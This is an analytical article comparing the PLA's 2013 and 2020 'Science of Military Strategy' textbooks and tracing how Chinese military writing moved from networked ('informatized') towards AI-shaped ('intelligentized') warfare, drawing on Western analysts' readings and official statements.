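# China's "Science of Military Strategy", 2013 and 2020: From Informatized to Intelligentized Warfare

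## The two textbooks and what their terms mean

*The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) is the title of two series of Chinese textbooks on planning and fighting wars at the highest level. Senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, study them. The PLA's Academy of Military Science (AMS), its main research body, publishes one series. The PLA's National Defense University (PLA NDU), which trains senior commanders and is unrelated to the American university of the same name, publishes the other. Foreign readers mostly use the 2013 AMS edition and the August 2020 PLA NDU revision.

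The two books differ most visibly on what kind of war is coming. The 2013 book bases its account on the information networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons. The 2020 book explains in a postscript that it was revised partly to keep up with a "major trend in the form of warfare", a shift from networked war towards war shaped by artificial intelligence. The translation is by Joel Wuthnow, a PLA specialist at the American National Defense University, who reviewed the book in China Brief in 2021 in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. The shift is incomplete, because the 2020 book still describes the wars China may have to fight as "informatized", the PLA's word for networked war.

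People in Washington or Taipei read a textbook for Chinese officers mainly because China keeps its formal military strategy mostly secret. When the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, posted a Chinese copy of the 2013 edition, it quoted the analyst Joe McReynolds, who wrote that "China hands in the West" closely scrutinize each new edition. According to the group's *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*, that edition contained the PLA's first explicit acknowledgement that it has "network attack forces", meaning units for offensive cyber operations, and restated China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

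In the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, McReynolds justified relying on texts by pointing out that outsiders can count submarines and aircraft but cannot see cyber weapons. Military AI poses much the same problem, since a satellite photograph of a drone reveals very little about how much of the flying and targeting its software does.

### Two series, seven books

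| Date | Publisher | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | AMS | First AMS edition |
| 1999 | PLA NDU | PLA NDU edition |
| 2001 | AMS | Second AMS edition (English translation, Beijing, 2005) |
| 2013 | AMS | Third AMS edition |
| April 2015 | PLA NDU | New PLA NDU edition |
| May 2017 | PLA NDU | Revision of the 2015 edition |
| August 2020 | PLA NDU | Further revision of the 2015 edition |

The 2020 book is therefore the second revision of the 2015 one. It does not succeed the 2013 book, although some reference lists count it as the Academy's fourth edition. The mistake matters for tracking Chinese thinking over time, because comparing the 2013 and 2020 books mixes seven years of change with a change of authors and institution.

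Some evidence suggests that the difference between the two institutions matters. Kania (2015), in *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy*, compared the 2013 AMS edition with the PLA NDU edition of April 2015 and found "an interesting contrast" in how they treat conflict in cyberspace, though the books appeared less than two years apart. Some of the apparent change between 2013 and 2020 may therefore be a lasting difference between the institutions, and comparing the PLA NDU versions of 2015, 2017 and 2020 is a better way to identify what is new.

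Major General Shou Xiaosong led the team of 35 military scholars who wrote the 2013 edition, and Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army Textbooks* (2015) lists him as its editor. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research body that has published English translations of both books, reports that the subject became a "key-point" research topic for the whole PLA in 2011 and that the text went through "very high-level review".

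Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then deputy commandant of PLA NDU, headed the university's small drafting team. Its members included Major General Lou Yaoliang and two professors from the university's strategy research office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each of the 25 chapters, and the team combined them into a 452-page book that, in Wuthnow's view, reads as a coherent whole. Xiao had also led the drafting in 2015 and 2017, so a change of chief editor does not explain differences in wording among the three versions.

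Xiao is a career teacher of strategy. The *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023) records that he served as acting deputy chief of staff of the South China Sea Fleet, ran the university's strategy department, and wrote earlier books on controlling wars and on the use of armed forces short of war. The 2020 textbook has chapters on both subjects. By 2023 he was the university's president.

PLA NDU trains commanders ranked senior colonel (just below major general) and above, and it has used earlier editions in its courses. Kania describes the AMS and PLA NDU books as teaching and reference works for senior officers.

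No edition later than August 2020 had appeared in English-language work on the PLA by December 2026. In October 2025, *Codifying Intelligentized Warfare* (Mayer, 2025) still used the 2020 revision. A later edition may exist, since foreign analysts can be slow to notice or digest a Chinese textbook, and CASI's translation of the 2020 one appeared only in January 2022. PLA NDU's last three versions were also only two and three years apart, so more than six years without a known new one is a little surprising.

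AMS publishes new editions less often, roughly every 15 years by McReynolds's estimate, which would put the next one in the late 2020s. That edition may never appear, however. Wuthnow notes in China Brief that PLA contacts have suggested a new division of labour, with PLA NDU covering strategy and AMS covering the lower levels of warfare.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA writers describe military modernization with three terms that are easy to confuse because they look alike in English. An attack on an enemy destroyer shows how they differ.

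**Mechanization** (机械化) means equipping a force with modern ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles. A mechanized coastal force has truck-mounted missile launchers, each with its own radar, and each crew fires at the targets its radar can find.

**Informatization** (信息化), also translated as "informationization", means linking sensors, commanders and weapons through information networks. For example, a patrol aircraft spots a destroyer far out at sea and sends the ship's position over a data link to a headquarters, which orders a launcher hundreds of kilometres away to fire. The launcher's crew never sees the ship. The missile may be the same model used before informatization, and most of the gain comes from the network.

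**Intelligentization** (智能化) means bringing AI, autonomy and related technology into weapons, command and support. In the same attack, software might pick out the destroyer from nearby merchant ships and divide the targets among a group of drones, which might carry on even if jamming cut them off from their operators. Machines would then do some of the recognizing and deciding, whereas in the networked version they only carry messages.

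These build on one another more than they replace one another, since a drone swarm still needs airframes and data links. "Intelligentized" is the loosest of the terms. Wuthnow takes it to cover robotics, big data, nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons as well as AI. A Chinese author who calls for "intelligentized equipment" may have machine learning in mind, or may mean little more than "advanced", so how often the word appears is a poor measure of how much a text is about AI.

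The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) translated the 2020 book with an automated engine and warns in *In Their Own Words* that it expects "inconsistencies and errors". The engine often translates 智能化 as "intelligence", which in a military text normally means information about the enemy. Chinese has a different term for that (情报), so an English passage that seems to be about spying may be about AI. Several human teams worked on the 2013 translation, so small differences in wording between the two English texts are weak evidence that the originals differ until someone checks the Chinese.

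**System confrontation** (体系对抗) is the PLA's idea that modern war is a contest between whole networks of forces, and that a side wins by paralysing the other's network. A commander who thinks this way might attack the satellites and command posts that an enemy destroyer relies on for targeting, rather than the destroyer itself.

The PLA uses the term **form of war** (战争形态) to describe the type of warfare that defines an era, much as a historian might speak of the age of sail. Mechanized war was one form and informatized war is another. The argument in the 2020 book is about whether a new form has begun to replace informatized war.

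The narrower term **informatized local war** (信息化局部战争) refers to the kind of war the PLA prepares to fight. "Local" means limited in aims and area, unlike a world war or an all-out nuclear exchange. A local war can still be large, and a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would count as one if both sides kept their aims limited. "Informatized" means that the fighting will depend on networks.

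The two terms concern different questions, so a writer can change position on one and not the other. Xiao's team could hold that the form of war is shifting towards intelligentization while telling officers to prepare for informatized local wars, much as a naval planner in 1860 could believe ironclads were the future and still have to plan for the next year with wooden ships.

### How much authority the books carry

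The **military strategic guidelines** (军事战略方针) are China's formal military strategy and have more authority than any textbook. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, sets and occasionally revises them, but has not published them in recent years. They rest on judgements such as the "basic operational form", the dominant way of fighting to which the PLA may have to adapt. They guide what forces the PLA builds, how it plans and where it deploys its units.

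Outsiders know the guidelines only from reports and hints. The political scientist Taylor Fravel reported an update in 2014. The 2020 postscript refers to new guidelines "for the new era", which Wuthnow takes to mean that the commission changed them again sometime after the party congress of October 2017.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* calls the 2013 edition a "capstone document" on China's "current military strategy", and the institute introduces the 2020 edition in the same words. Both descriptions can hardly be right at once. If Fravel and Wuthnow have the dates right, the commission has revised the guidelines twice since the 2013 edition came out, so that edition can at best reflect a strategy China has since changed. The 2020 edition has a better claim to describe current strategy, because it lists the new guidelines among the reasons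 for its revision.

Even so, Wuthnow's more modest label for the books, "doctrinal teaching materials", fits better. He says that they are not doctrine in themselves. Commanders have to follow doctrine, such as the outline for joint operations that the Central Military Commission issued in November 2020, three months after the 2020 textbook appeared. Officers learn from a textbook how their teachers want them to think, and it can include ideas that units do not yet practise. The PLA's standard text one level down, *The Science of Campaigns*, dates from 2006, and Wuthnow wondered how the PLA would reconcile its frequently updated teaching on strategy with such old material on campaigns.

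The books carry more weight than ordinary teaching material because of who wrote them. Wuthnow thinks the authors probably had access to classified or otherwise non-public documents, including the guidelines, and based some of their judgements on these. This is an inference from the authors' posts, but a reasonable one, since generals who train the PLA's future commanders could hardly do so without knowing the strategy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a similar middle position. CSIS's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* describes the 2020 book as an "authoritative study reference" for senior officers. Mayer goes further and describes a turn in the PLA's "doctrine", which is a stronger claim than a textbook can support.

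The textbooks compare more favourably with other Chinese writing. PLA officers publish a great deal about future war, much of it speculative, and McReynolds warns that they often speak only for themselves. A book written by a large institutional team and reviewed by senior officials is a safer guide to what the PLA accepts. It is probably also duller and slower to take up new ideas than the best individual work, because a committee tends to settle on what nobody objects to.

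Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, who have studied the 2020 book for CASI, also caution that censors shape what goes into these volumes and that foreigners may be among the intended readers. There is some evidence for the second point. In 2005 the PLA's Military Science Publishing House published an English translation of the AMS text, *The science of military strategy* (2005), with 25 pages of Chinese–English terms at the back, clearly meant for foreign readers. The 2013 edition was on open sale in China and Taiwan, according to a specialist quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, so Shou's team must have expected American analysts to buy it. The team also wrote that deterrence sometimes works better when different people say different things.

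PLA NDU uses the books to teach officers who may one day command China's forces, and a general who filled them with falsehoods to fool the Pentagon would be miseducating those officers. The books should therefore not be dismissed as propaganda. Leaving things out would do much less harm to the officers' education, so a capability or plan that the books never mention may well exist. A view that they set out at length is probably one that the PLA wants its officers to hold and does not mind foreigners knowing about. These points apply strongly to AI, where China has reasons both to look advanced and to hide the details.

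## What the 2013 and 2020 texts say about future war

The 2013 *战略学* (Shou Xiaosong et al., Academy of Military Science) sets out its view of modern war in Chapter 4 (pp. 87–102). The preface, dated September 2013, says the book will describe how the form of war might develop over the next 10 to 20 years. That period ends between 2023 and 2033, so some of the forecasts may still have several years to run.

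*Science of Military Strategy* traces change in war to politics and technology. Politics explains why wars stay limited. According to the book, the United States and the Soviet Union realized that nobody would win a nuclear war and turned to wars with limited aims. The major powers have since become economically dependent on one another as well. In the book's view, they can avoid all-out war with each other for a long time, but smaller wars will keep breaking out (pp. 88–91). Technology explains how those wars are fought. In the term "informatized local war," "local" reflects the political argument and "informatized" the technological one, so a shift from networks to AI would change only "informatized."

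The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* lists the wars that China might face (p. 99). The first is an attack by a "hegemonic state", meaning the United States, to halt China's rise, which the book considers unlikely but very dangerous. The second is a war over Taiwan, which it rates fairly high on both likelihood and danger. It classes these two as high-end local wars. Below them it puts clashes over islands and borders, then operations against terrorism and unrest. It says China most needs to prepare for a fairly large, intense war at sea, with nuclear weapons in the background (p. 100).

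### Information over matter and energy

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says that people make weapons with the same technology they use to make tools, and that they fight in the way they produce (p. 91). In its account, factories had made mass mechanized armies possible, and information technology was now making networked armies possible.

The Academy of Military Science's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* divides combat power into matter, energy and information. In a tank attack, the matter is the tanks and their crews, the energy is the fuel and explosive, and the information is what the commander knows about the enemy's location. Up to the age of mechanized war, armies grew stronger mainly by adding matter and energy, so people judged them by how many troops, tanks and ships they had. In informatized war, information directs the other two, and information systems replace tanks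 and ships as the centre of combat power (pp. 91–92). A smaller force could then beat a larger one by knowing better where to send its tanks.

The team also thought that informatization changes how wars are won (pp. 92–93). The older method was to destroy the enemy's troops and use up its resources, which wears down both sides. The team argued that a strong country can withstand losses of equipment and money but not of lives, will or political credibility. An informatized force can instead paralyse the enemy's system by striking its leaders, command centres and information hubs. The enemy may still have most of its soldiers but can no longer coordinate them.

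The main example is the Kosovo war of 1999. "Science of Military Strategy" says that Yugoslavia's ground forces did not suffer heavy losses but had no opportunity to use their strength (pp. 93–94). Kosovo is only a partial test of the theory, because NATO never sent an army against those forces and so nobody found out how well they could still fight.

### Seven characteristics of modern war

The chapter then lists seven characteristics of war under informatized conditions:

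1. Whole systems fight each other (pp. 93–94). The parts of a force depend on one another, so losing one can cost more than that part was worth. The team put this as arithmetic: 1 + 1 can be more than 2, and 2 − 1 can be less than 1.

2. Precision strikes from medium and long range decide the outcome (p. 94). A large mechanized army without such weapons can barely hit back at an opponent that has them.

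3. Networks support all operations (pp. 94–95). In Afghanistan, American special forces close to the enemy passed targets to aircraft in real time.

4. Information attacks and firepower work together (pp. 95–96). American campaigns open by jamming and blinding the enemy's radars and command systems, and information also makes the bombing more accurate. Guided weapons made up 0.2% of the munitions that American forces used in Vietnam, 8% in the Gulf War, 35% in Kosovo and over 60% in Afghanistan.

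5. The battlefield extends from land, sea and air into space and cyberspace (p. 96). A future war might begin in these two new domains.

6. The faster side beats the slower one (pp. 96–97). American forces needed 100 minutes to find, locate and strike a target in the Gulf War, 40 minutes in Kosovo, and about 10 in Afghanistan and Iraq.

7. "Unmanned, intangible, silent" war is beginning to appear (pp. 97–98).

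Nearly all the evidence comes from the American armed forces, and none from a Chinese operation. The list largely describes how the United States had fought since 1991, with a little extrapolation into the future.

The figures support a trend towards faster and more accurate attack, but the team named no source for either series. The first series shows the share of weapons that were guided, not the number, and the air campaign over Afghanistan was far smaller than the one over Vietnam. The 10-minute strikes were also against opponents that could do little to disrupt American networks. In the kind of war the PLA has to think about, an opponent able to jam data links and shoot down satellites might push the time back up.

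The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* warns against "superstition" about technology and says that actual wars never fully match the prospects that new technology seems to open up (p. 17).

### The 2013 forecast of unmanned war

The seventh characteristic shows that the PLA was interested in intelligent weapons before the 2020 book. The Academy of Military Science's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* said that combat systems had already become more precise, longer-ranged and better networked, and would now move faster "in the direction of intelligentization" (p. 97). Unmanned systems made up of highly automated, intelligent weapons would partly replace soldiers. Their widespread use would again revolutionize how forces fight and are organized, and even the form of war (p. 98).

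This prediction was bold for 2013, although the text says only that technology "may" make future war unmanned, intangible and silent. It states without hedging what would follow if these weapons spread.

However, only part of the forecast is about AI. "Intangible" refers to stealth, jamming and other ways of making weapons hard to find. "Silent" refers to lasers and to electromagnetic and biological technologies. Even "unmanned" is less about AI than the word suggests. The team cited Predator drones armed with Hellfire missiles in Afghanistan, more than 70 drones in the Libyan war of 2011, and an American fleet of over 10,000 drones. But human crews flew the Predator by remote control, so its success showed what a good data link could do and was little evidence of whether software could choose a target. These pages also contain nothing about software that helps commanders make decisions,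 which is a large part of what PLA writers now mean by intelligentization.

Elsewhere, the book treats intelligence as a quality that informatized forces acquire, not yet as a separate stage of modernization. It says modern war is developing along two lines (p. 94). Informatization makes weapons more "precise, controllable and intelligent", and mechanization gives them more range, speed and power. It later describes operations as becoming long-range, fast, precise and "intelligentized" (p. 106).

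The forecast also had little effect on the team's 2013 advice about the wars China might fight, which treated intelligent weapons mostly as something China expected to face. The nine main types of combat operation listed for the PLA (p. 100) include blockades, seizing islands, missile defence and cyber operations, but none is specifically unmanned or intelligent. Drones appear in the advice on fighting methods only as targets that the PLA should keep finding new ways to attack, along with stealth aircraft, cruise missiles, carrier groups and satellites (p. 101).

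### Why English word counts mislead

Searching the English translation of the 2013 edition for "intelligentization" will not turn up the forecast, because the human translators rendered 智能化 (p. 97) as "intellectualization". The China Aerospace Studies Institute's machine translation engine, which often translates the word as "intelligence", might have produced "in the direction of intelligence".

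Counting the word "intelligence" in the two English texts is an unreliable way to measure the PLA's growing interest in AI, because the count would show some increase even if the Chinese wording were the same in both years. The 2013 translation sometimes uses "intellectualization" instead, so its count leaves out passages of a kind that the 2020 count includes. Both counts also include ordinary references to spying and reconnaissance.

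Searching the Chinese text is much more reliable but can still miss relevant passages. The phrases "intelligent weapons" (p. 98) and "precise, controllable and intelligent" (p. 94) use the shorter word 智能, so a search for the full three-character term finds neither.

Human translators get numbers wrong too. According to the Chinese text on p. 96, American forces in recent wars relied on satellites for 100% of their navigation and over 90% of their communications. The English version gives the navigation figure as 10%. This error makes American forces seem hardly to need satellites for navigation, and makes the team's case for treating space as the new high ground look much weaker than it was.

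### The intelligent domain in 2020

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, edited by Xiao Tianliang, devotes much more space to AI than the 2013 text. Chapter 9 has a section on the "intelligent domain" (pp. 174–180), and Chapter 10 discusses AI again in describing the wars that China may have to fight (pp. 181–187).

| | 2013 edition | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Main passages on intelligent systems | Last of seven characteristics of war (pp. 97–98) | A section of Chapter 9 (pp. 174–180) and the last of six characteristics of war (pp. 181–187) |
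| Their expected role | Partly replace soldiers | Dominate the battlefield |
| Their state at the time | Beginning to appear | In its infancy |
| How to build the force | Coordinate mechanization and informatization (p. 82) | Mechanization as the foundation, informatization as the lead, intelligentization as the direction (p. 342) |
| The war to prepare for | Informatized and local | Informatized and local |

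The Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition also has a chapter on military competition in particular domains, but it covers only nuclear weapons, space and cyberspace (pp. 169–197). It predicts that such lists will grow as economic, technical and military activity expands (p. 8). The 2020 edition gives AI its own section, treating it as a field in which countries compete, whereas the 2013 edition treats it as one feature of new weapons.

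The forecast is also stronger. Machines that "partly replace" soldiers could still play a supporting role in a war fought mostly by people, but if intelligent systems dominate the battlefield, a force without them is likely to lose even if it is strong in other ways.

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* improved on the 2013 edition's forecast more than on its evidence. It also argues from the use of drones, and the argument has the same weakness as in 2013. Armed forces that buy many drones clearly find them useful, but the purchases do not show how much the machines decide for themselves. Drones could become far more common while people continued to choose nearly every target. To show that intelligent systems will dominate, the 2020 edition would have needed evidence that forces relying on machine judgement beat forces relying on human judgement, and there was very little such evidence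 from real wars at the time.

The section describes the field as still in its infancy. This is consistent with the forecast, since an immature technology can become decisive later, but it makes the timing very uncertain. The section does not indicate whether to expect intelligent systems to dominate in 2030 or in 2050.

The 2020 text also makes five recommendations for the intelligent domain. This seems a more important change than its bolder forecast, because Chapter 4 of the 2013 text described what the Americans were building and how the PLA might shoot it down. By 2020, senior officers were learning that the PLA should develop its own intelligent systems.

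### A war that is still informatized

Chapter 10 of the 2020 text, which begins on p. 181 directly after the section on the intelligent domain, is much more cautious. It still calls the wars that China may have to fight informatized, and lists intelligentization last among their six characteristics. Intelligentization may be last because it is the newest development, as the last item in the 2013 list was, and not because it is the least important. But the chapter still treats it as part of informatized war, and in that respect stays close to the 2013 scheme.

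Mayer reads the 2020 book as making intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict". This fairly describes the long-term forecast in Chapter 9, but not Chapter 10, which puts networks at the center of the war to prepare for and treats AI as a growing part of them. Some of the wording may also predate 2020, since China Brief found the book broadly similar to the 2017 revision.

The formula on p. 342 brings the two chapters together, with mechanization as the foundation, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction. A navy following it would still need modern ships. Linking those ships to sensors and headquarters would for now take priority over buying experimental robots, but the navy would also design its ships with more autonomous systems in mind.

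The equivalent instruction in the 2013 edition had only two parts, mechanization and informatization (p. 82). That edition did say that combat systems were moving in the "direction" of intelligentization, but as a forecast about weapons. The 2020 edition added intelligentization to the instruction as a third part, making it a guide for building the whole force. This addition is better evidence of a change in thinking than the number of pages on AI, because it affects how officers should set priorities.

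The 2020 postscript cites a change in the form of war (p. 452), and the preface to the 2013 edition also mentions new developments in the form of war. In 2013, however, the change under way was from mechanized to informatized war (p. 4), and the Academy of Military Science team expected informatized war to mature over the following years (p. 17).

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* describes a transition to intelligentized warfare only seven years after the 2013 text described the transition to informatized warfare as unfinished. The two can overlap, since a force may begin using AI before all its units share a working network. The 2013 text says the PLA was not yet modern enough to win an informatized local war (p. 86). If much of that gap remained in 2020, there was a practical reason for the 2020 text to keep informatization in the lead.

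## What changed between revisions, and how CASI and others read it

AMS produced the 2013 book and PLA NDU produced the 2020 one, so comparing them cannot show whether the PLA changed its mind about AI or PLA NDU was keener on it than AMS all along.

PLA NDU's May 2017 and August 2020 revisions make a fairer comparison. Xiao Tianliang led the drafting of both, and the chapter titles are almost identical, so most differences should come from what happened in those three years. Some may instead come from the university replacing some of the specialists who wrote the chapters.

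Two studies compare the revisions. Joel Wuthnow's article in China Brief looks mainly at which chapters and sections the drafting team added or rewrote. *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details*, by Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee (CASI, January 2022), examines the text in more detail, down to single terms and sentences.

### What the drafting team changed

The 2020 book has 452 pages and 25 chapters, against 442 pages and 24 chapters in 2017. Chapters in both versions average about 18 pages, so a new chapter of ordinary length would more than fill the ten extra pages, and the 2020 book also adds several sections elsewhere. Unless the layout changed, the revision must have cut or shortened a fair amount of older material.

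Clay and Lee counted over 1,200 edits, or between two and three per page. That total is hard to interpret by itself, because an edit can be anything from one word to a whole section. But it suggests that the revision team went through the text closely, so wording left unchanged in 2020 probably stayed because nobody objected to it.

Several of the changes concern AI. Wuthnow found that the section of Chapter 10 on the characteristics of "informatized local wars" was new in 2020. In it, the team wrote that the "intelligentized features" of such wars are becoming "steadily more apparent" (p. 185). The team therefore chose to call China's future wars "informatized" with intelligentization in mind, rather than leaving an outdated label from 2017 in place.

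Most of the service chapters also gained intelligentization as a requirement. The 2017 text on naval equipment dealt with mechanized and informatized systems, while the rewritten version calls for progress on a range of "intelligentized equipment" (p. 367). The one wholly new chapter, on joint logistics, calls for "unmanned and intelligentized" support. The team added it because the PLA had created its Joint Logistic Support Force in September 2016, too late for the 2017 revision to cover.

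Clay and Lee found the same change in the vocabulary, with "informatization" widened to "informatization and intelligentization". The longer phrase can add little. In a new section on wartime political work, the PLA NDU team wrote that enemy psychological warfare and attempts to encourage defections had grown more intense in "informationized and intelligentized" wars. That argument doesn't depend on AI, and it would have worked about as well with the older word alone. The wider phrase is good evidence that intelligentization had become standard vocabulary at PLA NDU by 2020, but weaker evidence that the team had thought through what AI would change.

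Many of the other changes have little to do with AI. The 2017 revision described eight major types of war operation, and the 2020 revision added two more: strategic reconnaissance and early warning, and joint operations to control important sea areas far from China. It also rewrote the chapter on the People's Armed Police, which had taken over the coast guard in 2018.

The most telling of these changes may be in Chapter 13, where the team wrote that the "basic operational form", or dominant way of fighting, had moved from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new term means closer coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive domain" of perception and thought. The choice of a term about coordination suggests that the team did not believe AI already determined how wars are fought, since this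 chapter was the natural place to say so.

Wuthnow concluded that the revision was "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy. Clay and Lee date the topic of intelligent technology to the 2017 revision (endnote 59), which supports this conclusion. On AI, the largest visible difference between the 2013 and 2020 books is the section on the "intelligent domain", and some form of it was probably in print by May 2017. The 2020 team then extended the idea from one specialized topic to the rest of the book.

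The comparison between revisions does not show how the subject got into the 2017 text. PLA NDU may have added it in response to events after 2015, such as the Pentagon's efforts to regain a technological lead through AI and autonomy. Finding out would require comparing the 2015 and 2017 versions in the same way.

### What a deleted warning can show

Clay and Lee also drew a bolder conclusion from the edits, that the PLA was becoming more confident. In the two changes most relevant to this conclusion, the team reworded one aim so that China would lead instead of follow, and deleted a warning against technology traps hyped by strong military powers.

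The idea behind the warning is that a rich rival can exaggerate a technology's promise to tempt other countries into wasting money on it. Some people believe the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s did this to the Soviet Union. An armed force that trusts its own scientific judgement has less reason to fear such traps, so the deletion is what one would expect if confidence had grown.

Other reasons could also explain the deletion. The team may have concluded that AI was obviously not a trap, which implies nothing about how well the PLA was doing with it. Xi Jinping had publicly called for faster military intelligentization in October 2017, after the earlier revision came out, and it would have been awkward to keep a passage hinting that the whole field might be an American trick. Or an editor may have needed the space, given how much new material the team fitted into ten extra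 pages.

The official mood in 2020 also makes that year's edition harder to interpret. In *Projecting Strength in a Time of Uncertainty*, Wuthnow (2020) told a US congressional commission that the Communist Party had long treated 2020 as a milestone for military modernization. Chinese officials and media were projecting confidence that the PLA would meet its goals despite the pandemic. A textbook published that August would probably have sounded confident whatever its writers privately thought.

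In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, and found that those insisting on the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim treats this as evidence of a position that the institution has repeatedly authorized, and makes no claim about what officers believe. The same caution applies to what the newspaper leaves out. By that standard, one sentence cut once from one textbook is thin evidence. It shows that the drafting team no longer wanted to teach the warning, but not whether the PLA had stopped believing it.

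The change from following to leading is somewhat better evidence, since someone had to write the new wording and get it past reviewers. But the wording states an aim, and a force may announce that it means to lead precisely because it is behind. Xi had also already set the goal of a world-class military by mid-century.

Outsiders at the time still saw China as a follower in intelligentized warfare. Masaaki Yatsuzuka's (八塚正晃) *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争* (2019), a commentary on the subject for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, described China as responding to a trend set by the United States and Russia. Chinese articles on intelligentized warfare often cited American and Russian programmes as precedents. One in PLA Daily cited an American robotics roadmap from 2013 and a Russian plan for military robots from 2014.

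Clay and Lee's inference is plausible, but the edits better support the narrower claim that by 2020 PLA NDU wanted its students to treat AI as an opportunity to pursue and was less worried that they would pursue it too eagerly.

### When Chinese leaders expect intelligentized war

Readers can also compare the textbooks with Party and government publications, which are more authoritative but usually vaguer.

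| Date | Statement | Main wording | Place of intelligentized war |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Defence white paper | War is changing faster towards informatized war | Absent |
| October 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress | Speed up military intelligentization | Future, as something to build towards |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | First signs of intelligentized war | Emerging |
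| October 2020 | Central Committee plenum | Speed up the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization | Future, as one of three linked tasks |
| October 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress | Study informatized and intelligentized war, and develop unmanned, intelligent forces faster | Emerging |
| March 2026 | Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan | Refers to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to an intelligentized military system | Emerging |
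| July 2026 | Xi to the Politburo | "Gradually build" an intelligentized military system | Emerging, with the system still to be built |

Fravel (2015), in *China's New Military Strategy*, read the 2015 white paper as confirmation that China had officially adjusted its strategy towards winning "informationized local wars". The previous formula was local wars "under informatized conditions". Dropping "conditions" made the network the defining feature of a war rather than its setting. China has not yet added "intelligentized" to the official name for the wars it prepares to fight.

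Yatsuzuka compared the white papers of 2015 and July 2019. In the later one, the government repeated its judgement that the shift towards informatized war was speeding up, and added that the first signs of intelligentized war had appeared. The official English version puts intelligent warfare "on the horizon", which sounds more distant than the Chinese. Yatsuzuka thought the addition showed some consensus within the PLA on preparing for such a war, but doubted how far officers had worked out what would make it different.

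The government's last public statement before the textbook, in 2019, described war as still becoming informatized. Thirteen months later, Xiao's team wrote in the textbook's postscript of a shift from informatized to intelligentized war. The textbook therefore went further than the government had, which gives some support to those who think the book is important.

The team also gave the new military strategic guidelines as a reason for the revision, but later research suggests that little in them was new. Yatsuzuka, writing within months of their appearance, took the guidelines to be a strategy designed with intelligentized war in mind. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, checked this more systematically, searching official and semi-official sources for new terminology after January 2019 on each of the six components of a Chinese strategic guideline.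 Apart from the strategy's name, they found nothing to indicate a major change, and concluded that it was largely a relabelling of the 2014 strategy.

They thought this might be unusual, since all nine strategies adopted between 1949 and 2014 had made at least minor substantive changes. The method could miss a change that officials did not publish. But judging by public sources, one of the main changes the textbook team cited as a reason for revising its book was mostly a new name. A newer phrase for the type of war to prepare for did appear 13 times in PLA Daily in 2021, but no authoritative source confirmed that it had replaced "informatized local wars".

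The October 2020 plenum, held two months after the textbook came out, put intelligentization alongside the older tasks of mechanization and informatization, much as the textbook does. It tied all three to goals for 2027, the PLA's centenary. By the 2022 congress, Xi was asking the PLA to study informatized and intelligentized war together. He treated intelligentized war as developed enough to study but did not separate it from informatized war.

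Analysts read China's newest five-year plan differently. Nishanth P, writing for the defence publisher Janes in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, says the plan prioritizes this shift. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares it with the two previous plans. The references to unmanned and intelligent warfare are new among the plans issued under Xi, but Tang found that the material on combat capability largely repeats earlier language. Tang argues that when the same instructions keep reappearing, earlier efforts have probably fallen short. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, calls high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice".

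Xi's remarks of 30 July 2026 have the same mixture of old and new. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should make more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, deepen its use of networked information systems, and "gradually build" an intelligentized military system. "Gradually" is more cautious than his 2017 call for acceleration, although that call was about a general direction rather than a whole system. Xi also still included the networks among the things to improve, more than a decade after informatized local war became the official standard.

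American officials place the change further off. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that China is speeding up its work on military AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. According to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China believes that the next military revolution "will occur when militaries transition to 'intelligentized' warfare". The future tense comes from the Pentagon's paraphrase, and not all Chinese writing uses it. A PLA Daily article of 17 November 2026 described intelligent technology as already reshaping how war works and how forces organize to fight. PLA Daily articles need official approval, but a single article carries much less weight than a white paper or a speech by Xi.

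### A turn or an increment

Mayer makes the strongest claim about the 2020 book, calling it a "decisive doctrinal turn". He argues that Chinese strategists had thought in terms of networks since the 1990s, and that the 2020 text made it official that future wars would depend on machine intelligence and on people and machines working together to decide faster than the enemy. Mayer expects the Party to use AI to tighten central control and give senior leaders a closer view of operations, whereas Western armed forces try to leave more decisions to subordinates.

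Mayer's short essay leaves out some of the support for this view. Xiao's team gave the move towards intelligentized war as a reason for revising the book and carried the idea into most of the service chapters. Those chapters teach officers what capabilities to build, and a demand for new naval equipment can influence budgets for decades. Even Wuthnow wrote that the PLA had "only just begun" to address these technologies in authoritative teaching materials. An idea can also matter a great deal before it changes the official term for a type of war.

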